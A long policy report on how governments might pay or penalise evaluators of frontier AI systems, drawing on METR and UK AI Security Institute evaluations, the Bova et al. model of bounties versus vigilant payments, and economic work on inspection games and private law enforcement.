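# Government incentives for regulators to evaluate frontier AI systems

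## What frontier evaluation requires and why regulators may not do it unaided

Government incentives for AI evaluators are the payments, penalties, budgets and legal duties that give evaluators a reason to examine AI systems well. An evaluator here is any body that examines AI systems for a regulatory purpose, such as a government agency or a private organisation with a government licence. These incentives matter most for frontier AI systems, the most capable systems at a given time. Frontier systems are the hardest to examine, and few people outside the companies that build them know how to do it.

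A regulator can often fulfil its formal duty without testing an AI system. It can ask a company for its safety policy and risk assessment, check that the required parts are there, and send the documents back if any are missing. Testing the system requires specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, a lot of computing power, access that the developer may not want to give, and test material that goes out of date within months. If a document check satisfies the law and nobody pays extra for testing, a regulator with a fixed budget has good reason to check only the documents.

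Hyperdimensional's early 2025 essay *On the US AI Safety Institute* describes laws such as Colorado's SB 205, which mainly required businesses that adopt AI to write long reports about the steps they had taken against every conceivable harm. Nobody had defined successful compliance, so a longer report gave a business more protection. This paperwork costs regulators little, but the essay cites an estimate that similar compliance in the European Union adds 5 to 17% to what companies spend on AI.

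### Three kinds of audit

*Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, sets out a common way of sorting this work into three types. In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether a company has the right policies and has followed them. In an empirical audit, the auditor measures what a system does from its inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this when it compared an American tool's predictions of reoffending with what happened over the following two years. In a technical audit, the auditor examines the system's data, source code and methods, and may interview the developers.

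Bova et al. (2024) adopt this scheme in *Both eyes open*, a game-theoretic study of how governments might pay AI auditors. They observe that current regulation relies mostly on governance audits, while only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence of what a system does. Those audits are expensive, and auditors seldom use them on the newest systems.

For frontier systems, the line between empirical and technical audits is blurry. The Forum counts tests through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model) as empirical. Bova et al. use some early trials of GPT-4 and Claude as their example of a technical audit, but those trials, run by METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested what the models could do. "Technical evaluation" here covers both kinds of audit and means directly testing what a system can do and how it fails, rather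 than checking a company's paperwork and procedures.

The work an evaluation requires depends on how confident its conclusions need to be. In June, METR (2026) published a quick evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, then a new model from Anthropic. METR staff ran the model through an API on 38 of their hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

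METR, a nonprofit, got more time and information that autumn. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. It took roughly half a person-year to study one question at one company, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model.

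Even with this access, METR could not look freely at internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny adds that, midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

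Evaluators can learn more from a company's documents when they also have inside information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. An official checking the public version for completeness would have had little basis for the same judgments.

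Evaluators also have to keep their tests hard enough. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built as a test. The institute then built harder tests with the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which an outsider with an ordinary account could not have arranged.

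Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend as well. An agency that pays for a good set of tests in one budget year should expect to need another in the next. The estimate also assumes a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so it depends partly on the evaluator's computing budget.

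### Who can be the evaluator

A government agency can do the testing itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). It also works with its American counterpart, CAISI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their joint examination of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

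Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out and with attracting top technical staff on lower salaries than private companies offer. But the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. The December results on two OpenAI models show that access did not end altogether. The institute's staff also write, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that they do not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

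Public regulators, including those that oversee a single sector such as finance or communications, may have the legal right to test a frontier system but nobody able to do it. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, Britain's competition authority can demand data and code from a business and compel people to attend interviews, and its financial regulator can commission a report from an outside expert. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* identifies gaps in regulators' skills and organisational capacity, as well as in their legal powers, because many of them have never had to inspect an algorithm.

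Government can also license private bodies to evaluate AI systems. The Forum's regulators thought that a regulator that delegates loses some control over how systems are checked but covers more of them than its own staff could. They suggested that private audits might work better alongside a regulator's own assessments than in place of them.

The most developed form of delegation is a regulatory market. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes a version in which government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators compete for the companies' business, and this competition is meant to produce better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour.

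### The cost gap and hidden quality

Competition alone will not lead evaluators to do careful work if that work loses money. Bova et al. distinguish high-quality evaluators, which have paid for the staff and tools to test frontier systems, from low-quality evaluators, which have not and are unlikely to notice when an advanced system's developer behaves unsafely. The two types differ in their detection rate, the probability that an evaluator finds unsafe behaviour when it is present. For simplicity, the model sets this rate to zero for low-quality evaluators.

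The model also gives a low-quality evaluator a net profit of 0 for each company it oversees and a high-quality evaluator a net profit of −1, assuming that talent and tools can cost more than AI companies will pay for the service. These numbers are in arbitrary units and are not estimates of what evaluation costs. Bova et al. defend the negative profit by arguing that high-quality evaluators would be common if their work already paid for itself. That seems fair, though the market is so young that they could be scarce for other reasons, such as companies refusing access.

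Government often does not know which evaluators are good. If it did, it could easily close the gap by paying only those. The British regulators found in 2022 that, outside highly regulated fields such as health and aviation, auditors could enter the market without any assurance of their quality, and that no agreed standards existed for judging an audit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls for independent checks on developers' safety claims, but also notes the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A report that finds no problems reads much the same whether the evaluator searched hard or barely looked, and if the system happens to be safe, the report is correct either way.

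Government can ask an evaluator about its staff and computing budget before granting a licence, and anyone can read METR's published work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs, and an official could ask for evidence of either. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, would add repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But these checks mostly show what resources an evaluator has bought, and its tests may be useless within months. To judge the quality of an evaluator's latest work, an official would need much of the same expertise. AI companies are better placed to judge it because they deal with the evaluator directly, and the model assumes that they can see an evaluator's quality before deciding how safely to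 behave.

If government cannot tell high-quality evaluators from low-quality ones and pays them all the same amount g for each company they oversee, a high-quality evaluator earns g − 1 and a low-quality evaluator earns g. With g at 1.2, they earn 0.2 and 1.2. With g at 10, they earn 9 and 10. The difference stays at 1 however much the government spends, so an evaluator that maximizes its earnings still chooses low quality.

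### Types of incentive

The solution is to tie money to something that government can observe and that differs between good and bad evaluators. Bova et al. compare a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour with a "vigilant incentive", which an evaluator keeps unless government finds that it missed something. Governments also have other instruments, several of which are used in other regulated industries.

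| Incentive | What triggers it | Does it reward evaluation or only make it possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | The evaluator oversees a company, whatever it finds | Only makes it possible; good and bad work earn the same |
| Bounty | The evaluator catches unsafe behaviour | Rewards it, but only when there is something to catch |
| Vigilant payment | Every evaluator receives it; government takes it back on finding that the evaluator missed unsafe behaviour | Rewards it, even when companies behave safely |
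| Penalty for negligence | A court or agency finds that the evaluator did not take proper care | Rewards care by making carelessness costly; pays for nothing |
| Reward for a good record | The evaluator's past findings hold up over time | Rewards it, after a delay |
| Capacity funding | A budget decision that does not depend on findings | Only makes it possible, by paying for staff, computing power and tools |
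| Demand created by law | A statute obliges companies to obtain an evaluation | Only makes it possible, by creating customers |

An incentive rewards evaluation if the evaluator is better off doing the work well than badly. Capacity funding fails this test, as a flat payment does, because an agency can spend the money on people who review documents. A legal duty to obtain an evaluation also fails, and may make matters worse if companies can buy the cheapest evaluation that satisfies the statute.

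Funding that makes evaluation possible without rewarding quality can still matter a great deal. A high-quality evaluator with a profit of −1 cannot stay in business, but a flat payment of 1.2 would keep it going, and some evaluators want to do the work well for reasons other than profit. METR did its autumn assessment without payment from Anthropic, and the British institute's specialists accept less than they could earn elsewhere. The model excludes such motives because its evaluators copy peers who earn more. Flat funding will achieve more the more an evaluation system relies on mission-driven organisations, while a market of firms competing on price would need rewards for quality.

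Rewards also require some existing capacity, because an evaluator has to hire staff and build tests before it can collect a bounty. A penalty for negligence gives an underfunded evaluator a reason to leave the field. None of the seven instruments guarantees access to the system unless the law that creates the demand also obliges the company to provide it. Where access depends on goodwill, the company under test can use it as an incentive of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

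## Choosing what the payment rewards

Government can pay evaluators a bounty, which it owes only when they catch a company behaving unsafely. The evaluators with the best tools should catch the most. Another option is a vigilant payment, which an evaluator loses only when government discovers a miss. In a model by Bova et al., vigilant payments can sustain careful evaluation, while bounties leave nobody doing it in the long run. This result depends heavily on the assumption that companies can see how good their evaluator is before they decide how safely to behave.

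Bova et al. renamed parts of their model between the 2023 preprint and the 2024 journal article but kept the payoffs the same. The "private regulators" became "auditors", and the "Bounty Incentives" became an "Adversarial Incentive".

### The race between companies

The evaluator first chooses high or low quality. Each AI company sees this choice and then decides how to behave. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it takes precautions only under a high-quality evaluator.

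The companies are racing to be first with a major new AI capability, and the winner gets a prize, B. This part of the model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). A company that takes precautions needs W rounds of work to finish, while one that skips them needs only W/s, where s is the speed advantage from skipping them. Skipping precautions also brings a disaster risk, p_r, which is the probability that the company loses everything it has gained. Two companies that behave alike have an equal chance of winning.

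Bova et al. illustrate the model with a prize worth 100 per round of safe development (B/W = 100), a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6. The figures here leave out the cost of precautions and the income from existing products, which are small by comparison. Two safe companies can expect 50 each. An unsafe company that races a safe one always finishes first, and its speed makes the prize worth 150 per round. It keeps the prize only 40% of the time, so it can expect 60, and the safe company gets nothing. Two unsafe companies split the 60 and can expect 30 each.

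Each company would earn more if both were safe (50) than if both were unsafe (30). But each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does.

The same comparison gives a general rule that safe development is better for the two companies together when p_r > 1 − 1/s. Above that level of risk, the extra speed no longer makes up for the chance of losing everything. To work out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues in effect compare a company's payoffs from being safe and unsafe when its rival is equally likely to be either. In units of B/W, the two possible payoffs from being safe add up to 1/2, and the two from being unsafe add up to (1 − p_r) × s × 3/2. Safety therefore spreads when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

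The dilemma zone lies between those thresholds, where the companies would all gain from safe development but choose unsafe development anyway. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone runs from a disaster risk of about 0.33 to about 0.78. Below 0.33, the companies are collectively better off developing unsafely. Above 0.78, the risk of losing their own winnings is enough to make them develop safely without an evaluator.

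Bova et al. print two inequalities the wrong way round. With p as the probability of avoiding disaster, they state that society prefers safety when p > 1/s and that safety wins out when p > 1/(3s). This would make precautions most attractive when disaster is least likely, which contradicts their own statement that companies are safe when risks are high. Both signs should be "less than", which gives the same zone as in Han and colleagues. The printed table of company payoffs also omits the factor s where an unsafe company meets a safe one. Using the table as printed would move the top of the zone from 0.78 to 0.71. Neither error affects what the evaluators earn.

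These thresholds are values for the chance that a company loses all its gains from one race. They are not estimates, and they depend on the speed advantage. At an advantage of 4, the zone runs from 0.75 to about 0.92. Bova et al. give a purely illustrative example for large language models, with risk centred on 0.5 and a speed advantage centred on 4. Most of that distribution falls outside the zone, where paying for evaluation would mainly slow companies down for little benefit.

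The basic model also defines "society" as only the companies, counting their combined winnings and leaving out the harm a disaster does to everyone else. When Bova et al. add that harm, evaluation becomes worthwhile in more cases.

Han and colleagues found that the zone grows when more than two companies race, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will cut corners and win. They also found that the problem reverses if the prize is far off. Companies then care more about steady income from their current products and can be more cautious than is good for them collectively. The case for paying evaluators therefore applies to a short race with a very large prize. Applying it to frontier AI assumes that frontier AI is such a race, as many people would say it is.

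A high-quality evaluator changes the companies' incentives. In the main example, it catches unsafe behaviour 60% of the time and slows the offender to half the speed of a safe company. A caught company then has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. The table uses the formulas from Bova et al., with a missing s restored.

| Expected winnings per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
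| Safe company, low-quality evaluator | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe company, low-quality evaluator | 60 | 30 |
| Safe company, high-quality evaluator | 50 | 40 |
| Unsafe company, high-quality evaluator | 44 | 25 |

Against either kind of rival, a company gets a higher payoff from being unsafe under a low-quality evaluator and from being safe under a high-quality one. A company that can tell which evaluator it faces therefore has good reason to be conditionally safe, meaning safe only when the evaluator is high-quality.

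### What the evaluator earns

Suppose the government offers 1.2 per company, either as a bounty or as a vigilant payment, to cover the cost gap of 1. The detection rates are again 0.6 for a high-quality evaluator and 0 for a low-quality one. The evaluator's net profit depends on how the companies behave.

| Companies are | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
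|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditionally safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the dilemma zone, the bottom row matters most. An evaluator that invests in quality under a bounty deters the companies from behaving unsafely, so it collects no bounty and loses its whole investment. If it stays low-quality, the companies behave unsafely and it catches none of them, but it breaks even because it has spent nothing. An evaluator that foresees this will not invest. Doubling the bounty makes no difference, because a high-quality evaluator never collects it.

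Under the vigilant payment, a high-quality evaluator deters companies from unsafe behaviour, keeps its 1.2 and earns 0.2 after costs. A low-quality evaluator encourages unsafe behaviour and then misses it, so government takes the money back. High quality is therefore more profitable by 0.2, provided that the payment is larger than the difference in cost between high- and low-quality evaluation and that government finds out about the misses.

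Bounties do better where companies are always unsafe. A bounty of 1.2 has an expected value of only 0.72 (1.2 × 0.6), which does not cover the cost of 1, but any bounty above about 1.67 would (1.67 × 0.6 is 1). A government facing widespread unsafe behaviour could use a bounty of that size to get evaluators to build tools. However, the income would stop once companies noticed the tools and started behaving safely.

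In the same row, the vigilant payment is weaker than the bounty, and a high-quality evaluator loses 0.57. That figure comes from multiplying the payment by 0.36, the square of the detection rate. Bova et al. don't explain why they square the rate, but it would make sense if one evaluator oversaw both companies in a race and had to catch both to keep the payment.

The top row shows a weakness of vigilant payments. When companies are always safe, there is nothing to miss, so every evaluator keeps the full 1.2. The vigilant payment then works like a flat payment, and evaluators that spend less earn more. The low-quality evaluator ends up with 1.2 and the high-quality one with 0.2.

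### How behaviour settles over time

So far the evaluators have reasoned ahead. Bova et al. also simulate what happens when 50 evaluators and 50 companies learn only by copying. From time to time, one of them compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer, and is more likely to imitate the peer the more the peer earns by comparison. If the peer's payoff is higher by one standard deviation of the possible payoffs, the chance of imitation is at least 90%.

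Occasionally someone also tries a new strategy at random. This happens so rarely that each new strategy either takes over its whole population or dies out before the next one appears. A new strategy that earns the same as the old one has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over by luck, and a better strategy has a higher chance.

This means that at almost any moment all the evaluators are doing the same thing and so are all the companies. With two kinds of evaluator and three kinds of company, there are six possible combinations. The model gives the probability of moving from each combination to the others, and those probabilities determine the long-run share of time the system spends in each.

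Suppose the government pays bounties, and that every evaluator starts out high-quality and every company unsafe. The companies soon learn to be safe or conditionally safe. The evaluators then have no unsafe companies left to catch, so they stop investing in quality. Conditionally safe companies immediately go back to acting unsafely, and unsafe companies gradually replace the always-safe ones. After that, almost nothing changes, because an evaluator that invested in quality again would deter companies from acting unsafely and lose money. In the simulation, no evaluator is high-quality in the long run, and companies act as they would without evaluators.

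Under vigilant payments, high-quality evaluators and conditionally safe companies often occur together, but not permanently. While all evaluators are good, conditionally safe and always-safe companies behave the same way and earn the same amount, so companies can drift into being always safe by chance. Evaluators can then earn 1.2 instead of 0.2 by dropping their standards. When they do, unsafe companies return and the evaluators start losing their payments.

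Vigilant payments do not prevent complacency, but unlike bounties, they let evaluators recover from it. Under low-quality evaluators, conditionally safe companies behave like unsafe ones, so companies can drift from unsafe to conditionally safe. An evaluator that invests then gains 0.2, and good evaluation spreads again.

The results are weaker for an industry as concentrated as frontier AI. When Bova et al. reduced the number of companies from 50 to about 10, the companies' behaviour became more erratic and fewer evaluators were high-quality in the dilemma zone. Reducing the number of evaluators had no effect, though the model leaves out direct competition between evaluators. Bova et al. also acknowledge that large companies may think ahead more, and copy their peers less, than the model allows.

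The loss of expertise is probably more serious in reality than in the simulation. In the model, an evaluator chooses its quality and can reverse that choice at any time for the same price. But Bova et al. point out that new AI capabilities require new methods of detection. An evaluator funded by bounties has no reason to develop those methods while companies are behaving well, so new risks can go unnoticed even though the evaluator is still operating. They compare this to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8. An evaluator that had let its specialists go would struggle to replace outdated tests at short notice. Payments that stop in quiet periods are therefore a poor way to maintain expertise.

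### If companies cannot see the evaluator's quality

All these results assume that companies know what kind of evaluator they face. The calculation below drops that assumption for one company and one evaluator. It is this report's own and does not appear in either version of the paper. Let g be the payment and u the probability that the company is unsafe, and suppose that government discovers every miss.

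Under a bounty, a high-quality evaluator collects g whenever it catches an unsafe company. If the detection rate is 0.6 and the company is unsafe with probability u, the evaluator collects g × 0.6 × u on average. A low-quality evaluator collects nothing. After subtracting the cost gap of 1, the gain from being high-quality is g × 0.6 × u − 1.

Under a vigilant payment, a low-quality evaluator keeps the money only when the company is safe. A high-quality evaluator also keeps it when the company is unsafe and it catches the problem. That extra case is again worth g × 0.6 × u, so the gain from quality is the same under both schemes. If g is 1.2, high quality leaves the evaluator 0.28 worse off than low quality when every company is unsafe, and 0.64 worse off when half are. The square in the original payoffs disappears because there is only one company to catch.

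When companies cannot react to the evaluator's quality, the bounty, which pays for a catch, and the vigilant payment, which takes money back for a miss, are equally good incentives. The vigilant payment is better only because companies can react. Suppose a company can see the evaluator's quality with probability v, and behaves safely if it sees high quality and unsafely if it sees low quality. The vigilant payment then gives the evaluator a stronger reason to invest in quality than the bounty does, by g × v, where g is the payment. With a payment of 1.2 and full visibility, investing gains the evaluator 0.2 under the vigilant payment and loses it 1 under the bounty, a difference of 1.2. At 50% visibility the difference is 0.6. If the companies that cannot see quality are all unsafe, investing then loses the evaluator 0.04 under the vigilant payment and 0.64 under the bounty.

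Social scientists have long studied the hidden version of this problem as the "inspection game", in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. Checking is wasted effort if nobody breaks the rule, but everyone would break it if nobody checked, so the only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) explains the strange consequence that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Harsher punishments lead to fewer inspections and do not change the amount of crime. In the AI example, evaluators are indifferent about quality when g × 0.6 × u equals 1, where g is the payment and u is the share of companies that are unsafe. A third of companies are unsafe when the payment is 5, and a sixth when it is 10. Fines on companies do not enter the equation. Paying evaluators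 more reduces unsafe behaviour here, whether the money comes as a bounty or a vigilant payment. But some unsafe behaviour always remains, because without it evaluators would have no reason to look.

The order of moves can overturn this. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, analyses an inspector who commits to a policy before potential offenders respond. In that version, a stronger incentive to enforce the law increases the number of offences, because an inspector who profits from catching people has a reason to leave some undeterred. Andreozzi notes that Tsebelis and Holler had already used the original inspection game to argue that economics cannot make clear predictions about law enforcement, and adding a first mover does not make the game's results any more intuitive.

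*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a study of private enforcement, supports this explanation. It considers a single enforcer whose income depends on the number of offences it detects. The enforcer knows that strong deterrence would cut its revenue, so government may be unable to get it to monitor intensively at all. An evaluator assigned to one AI company is in a similar position, and the bounty fails for much the same reason as in Bova et al.

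### What AI companies can observe

AI companies can see much of what their evaluators do, so an evaluator that does little work, such as sending two people for an afternoon, cannot easily pass itself off as serious. A developer that gives an evaluator access to a model can count the evaluator's requests. During METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic could see how many people METR sent and how long they stayed.

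Timing is a bigger problem for the model. A company makes many of its safety decisions during development, often before the evaluator has started work. At that stage it has to guess how the evaluator will act, based on a reputation that may be out of date.

*Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) suggests that reputation may be enough. In its model, an inspector who plans for the long term faces a population of short-sighted potential offenders, and does as well as if it could publicly commit to a rate of inspection. A permanent government institute, or a nonprofit with years of published evaluations, could build this kind of credibility. A newly licensed firm would have to work for some time before companies adjusted their behaviour to it, and until then the vigilant payment would have less of an advantage.

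Even if a company can see an evaluator's effort, it may not know the detection rate. It can count the evaluator's staff without knowing whether they will find a particular problem, especially if the evaluator keeps its best tests secret. But the company knows where it has cut corners and can judge whether the evaluator is looking in the right places. Evaluators therefore have some reason to be open about their resources, which deters companies, and to keep their test material secret, which makes the tests harder to prepare for.

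A bigger limitation is that unsafe behaviour is a deliberate choice in the model, whereas frontier AI systems can have dangerous abilities or flaws that their developers have not noticed. A company cannot hide a problem it does not know about, or remove it in response to a good evaluator. For such problems, u does not depend on what the evaluator does, so the bounty and the vigilant payment are equally strong incentives.

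For flaws that companies would want to know about, bounties buy the same effort for far less money than vigilant payments. Suppose one company in ten has an unsafe system without knowing it. For high-quality evaluation to break even under either scheme, the payment has to be about 16.7, because 16.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 is about 1. With bounties, government pays a high-quality evaluator an average of 1 per company. With vigilant payments, the evaluator keeps its money 96% of the time, so government pays an average of 16.

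### Older arguments about paying enforcers

Becker and Stigler considered a similar choice for police and other enforcers in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). In their summary, quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), one approach "penalizes malfeasance and other signs of weak enforcement", much as the vigilant payment does. They preferred the other approach, which "rewards success", as a bounty does.

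*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes their proposal, under which private firms would investigate crimes, catch offenders and prosecute them. A firm would keep the fine if it won its case and pay the defendant's legal expenses if it lost. England used a similar system for centuries. Parliament and towns paid bounties for convictions, and the Crown often split fines with the enforcer. England gradually abandoned this system during the nineteenth century.

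Landes and Posner objected that private enforcers would do too much. When offenders are hard to catch, a government can save money by setting a very high fine and catching only a few of them. A public police force can limit its efforts even when the fine is high, but a private enforcer receives the fine as a reward, so it spends more on catching people than society would want.

This seems to contradict Bova et al., whose evaluators do too little under bounties. The difference comes from what offenders can see. In the model of Landes and Posner, many small firms compete to catch the same pool of offenders, who respond to the overall chance of being caught and not to any particular firm. No single firm noticeably affects the crime rate, so none worries about deterring the offenders whose fines it collects. Enforcement expands until the average fine collected just covers the cost of catching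 someone, and some crime always remains, with its fines funding the enforcement. The hidden-quality calculation above follows the same logic.

An AI company usually knows who is evaluating it. A bounty scheme would look more like the one in Landes and Posner if many evaluators could test the same system and the company did not know which of them were competent. This is feasible for a public model, because any customer can send it requests. It is much harder before release, when the company controls access and has to decide whom to trust with its secrets.

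Becker and Stigler also suggested a way to make vigilant payments more affordable. As the study notes *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016) describe it, government pays enforcers enough that they would not risk their jobs by taking a bribe, and recovers the cost by charging them a fee to enter the profession. The same approach would work for the vigilant payment of 16.7. A high-quality evaluator expects to keep 16 of it and a low-quality evaluator 15. If government charges every evaluator 15 to take part, the high-quality one is left with 1, which covers its costs, and the low-quality one with nothing. The expected cost to government is then the same as for the bounty. The drawback is that the evaluator has to find the money first. A large accounting firm might manage this, but a nonprofit that relies on donations probably could not.

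### False alarms

In the model of Bova et al., evaluators can miss unsafe behaviour but never falsely report it. In their discussion, they argue that bounties would encourage false or exaggerated findings, especially when companies are trying hard to be safe and there is little to find. This would damage confidence in the whole system. It would also weaken companies' incentive to be safe, because a company that expects to be accused either way gains less from taking precautions.

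Exaggeration also removes the advantage a bounty is supposed to give good evaluators. A low-quality evaluator cannot find a serious problem in an advanced system, but it can write an alarming report about a minor one. If the government rewards that report, the evaluator earns the bounty without paying for proper testing. With so few agreed standards for what counts as unsafe, officials will struggle to tell exaggerated findings from genuine ones.

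Vigilant payments have a similar problem, which Bova et al. do not discuss. An evaluator loses its payment only when it misses something, so it can protect itself by calling every system unsafe. In the model, low-quality evaluators never do this, but a real one might. Companies would avoid such an evaluator if they could choose another, although letting companies choose creates other problems.

Some penalty for false alarms seems necessary under either scheme, such as the rule that a losing enforcer pays the defendant's expenses. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* finds that where police face little accountability, increasing it reduces both crime and false convictions, because officers investigate more carefully. Past a certain point, stronger penalties for wrongful arrest still protect the innocent but allow more crime. Similarly, AI evaluators who face strong penalties might keep quiet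 about a worrying but uncertain result. Much of the evidence about frontier systems is uncertain, so penalising every finding that later proved wrong would be a mistake. It would make more sense to penalise evaluators that misreport their evidence or overstate their confidence.

Bova et al. also object that bounties set evaluators against companies. Many of the people who care most about AI safety work inside those companies, and hostility would make it harder to agree on what the risks are. Companies might also attack the evaluators' credibility. It is unclear how much weight this objection deserves, because an evaluator that does its job will probably cause some friction with the companies it examines.

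Government can also create a bounty by accident. If it ranks evaluators by how many problems they have reported, and a good ranking helps them win future contracts, it is rewarding them for catching companies. Bova et al. recommend that reputation systems reward truthfulness instead.

### Why bug bounties are different

Many technology companies pay "bug bounties" to outside researchers who find security flaws in their products, and OpenAI announced a bug bounty programme in 2023. According to Bova et al., the evidence shows that these programmes consistently find vulnerabilities and cost about as much as hiring a few extra software engineers.

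Bug bounties succeed because the company wants the researcher to find something. The company sets up the programme itself, and a valid report usually takes it only the time needed to repair the flaw. Better researchers earn more, so skill is rewarded without any help from government. A software flaw also doesn't change with the skill of the person looking for it, which makes a bounty the cheaper option for this kind of problem.

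A bug bounty cannot replace a full evaluation. It attracts people who look for specific weaknesses, particularly those a malicious user could exploit, and it may miss problems in an AI system's basic design. It also does not show that a company has met a regulator's requirements.

Regulators might still want to use these programmes because they already exist and the companies pay for them. Bova et al. warn that this could bring back the problems of their model. If a regulator punished a company or blocked a product because of a bug bounty's findings, the company would no longer want good researchers to take part. It could narrow the programme's scope, cut the rewards, or dispute the reports.

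## Setting the size of the payment

A vigilant payment works only if it makes good evaluation more profitable than bad evaluation. In Bova et al.'s model, the smallest payment that does this depends on the difference in cost between high- and low-quality evaluators, and on how often low-quality evaluators catch unsafe behaviour.

When companies are conditionally safe, a high-quality evaluator earns g − 1, where g is the payment. A low-quality evaluator keeps the payment only if it catches the companies behaving unsafely. The model puts the chance of this at p_l², the square of its detection rate, so it earns g × p_l² on average. High quality is therefore more profitable when

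g > cost gap / (1 − p_l²)

If low-quality evaluators never catch unsafe behaviour, the payment has to exceed 1. If they catch it half the time, they keep the money a quarter of the time, and the minimum rises to 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

Squaring the detection rate again assumes that the evaluator has to catch both companies in a race. If it had to catch only one, an evaluator with a detection rate of 0.5 would keep the money half the time, and the minimum payment would be 2. Government could lower the minimum by making an evaluator with five clients lose the payments for all of them after one miss. A low-quality evaluator would then keep its money only 3% of the time, and a payment of 1.03 would be enough. But a good evaluator with a detection rate of 0.6 and five unsafe clients would keep its money only 8% of the time. The rule suits companies that a good evaluator can deter, but it is harsh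 on evaluators whose clients don't know about their own flaws.

The payment g also determines how competent the low-quality evaluators can be before the scheme fails. A payment of 1.2 works only if they catch less than about 41% of unsafe behaviour. Above that rate, government has to pay more and gets less for its money, because companies behave more similarly under the two kinds of evaluator.

Bova et al. use 1.2 because a payment barely above the minimum would make evaluators slow to learn that high-quality work is more profitable. They also assume that an evaluator would earn nothing elsewhere. A real evaluator may have better options, and may not want a business that one missed problem could destroy, so government might have to pay extra to get it to take part.

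### Paying too much

A large enough payment keeps evaluators high-quality even when they deter no companies from being unsafe. If companies are always unsafe, a high-quality evaluator earns 0.36g − 1, where g is the payment and 0.36 is the square of the evaluator's detection rate of 0.6. A low-quality evaluator earns nothing, so high quality is more profitable once g exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.78.

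A high payment can sustain good evaluation even where companies stay unsafe, which tends to happen when skipping precautions makes them much faster and the risk is fairly low. For example, if the speed advantage is 4 and the disaster risk is 0.5, which is below the dilemma zone, two unsafe companies have a combined expected payoff of 200 without an evaluator, compared with 100 if both were safe. A high-quality evaluator that catches 60% of unsafe behaviour and slows the offenders cuts the 200 to 140, but the companies still don't take precautions. Bova et al. call this overregulation. With a lower payment, good evaluation loses money in such cases, so evaluators stop doing it. But a lower payment also leads to more unsafe behaviour inside the dilemma zone, where evaluators sometimes lapse.

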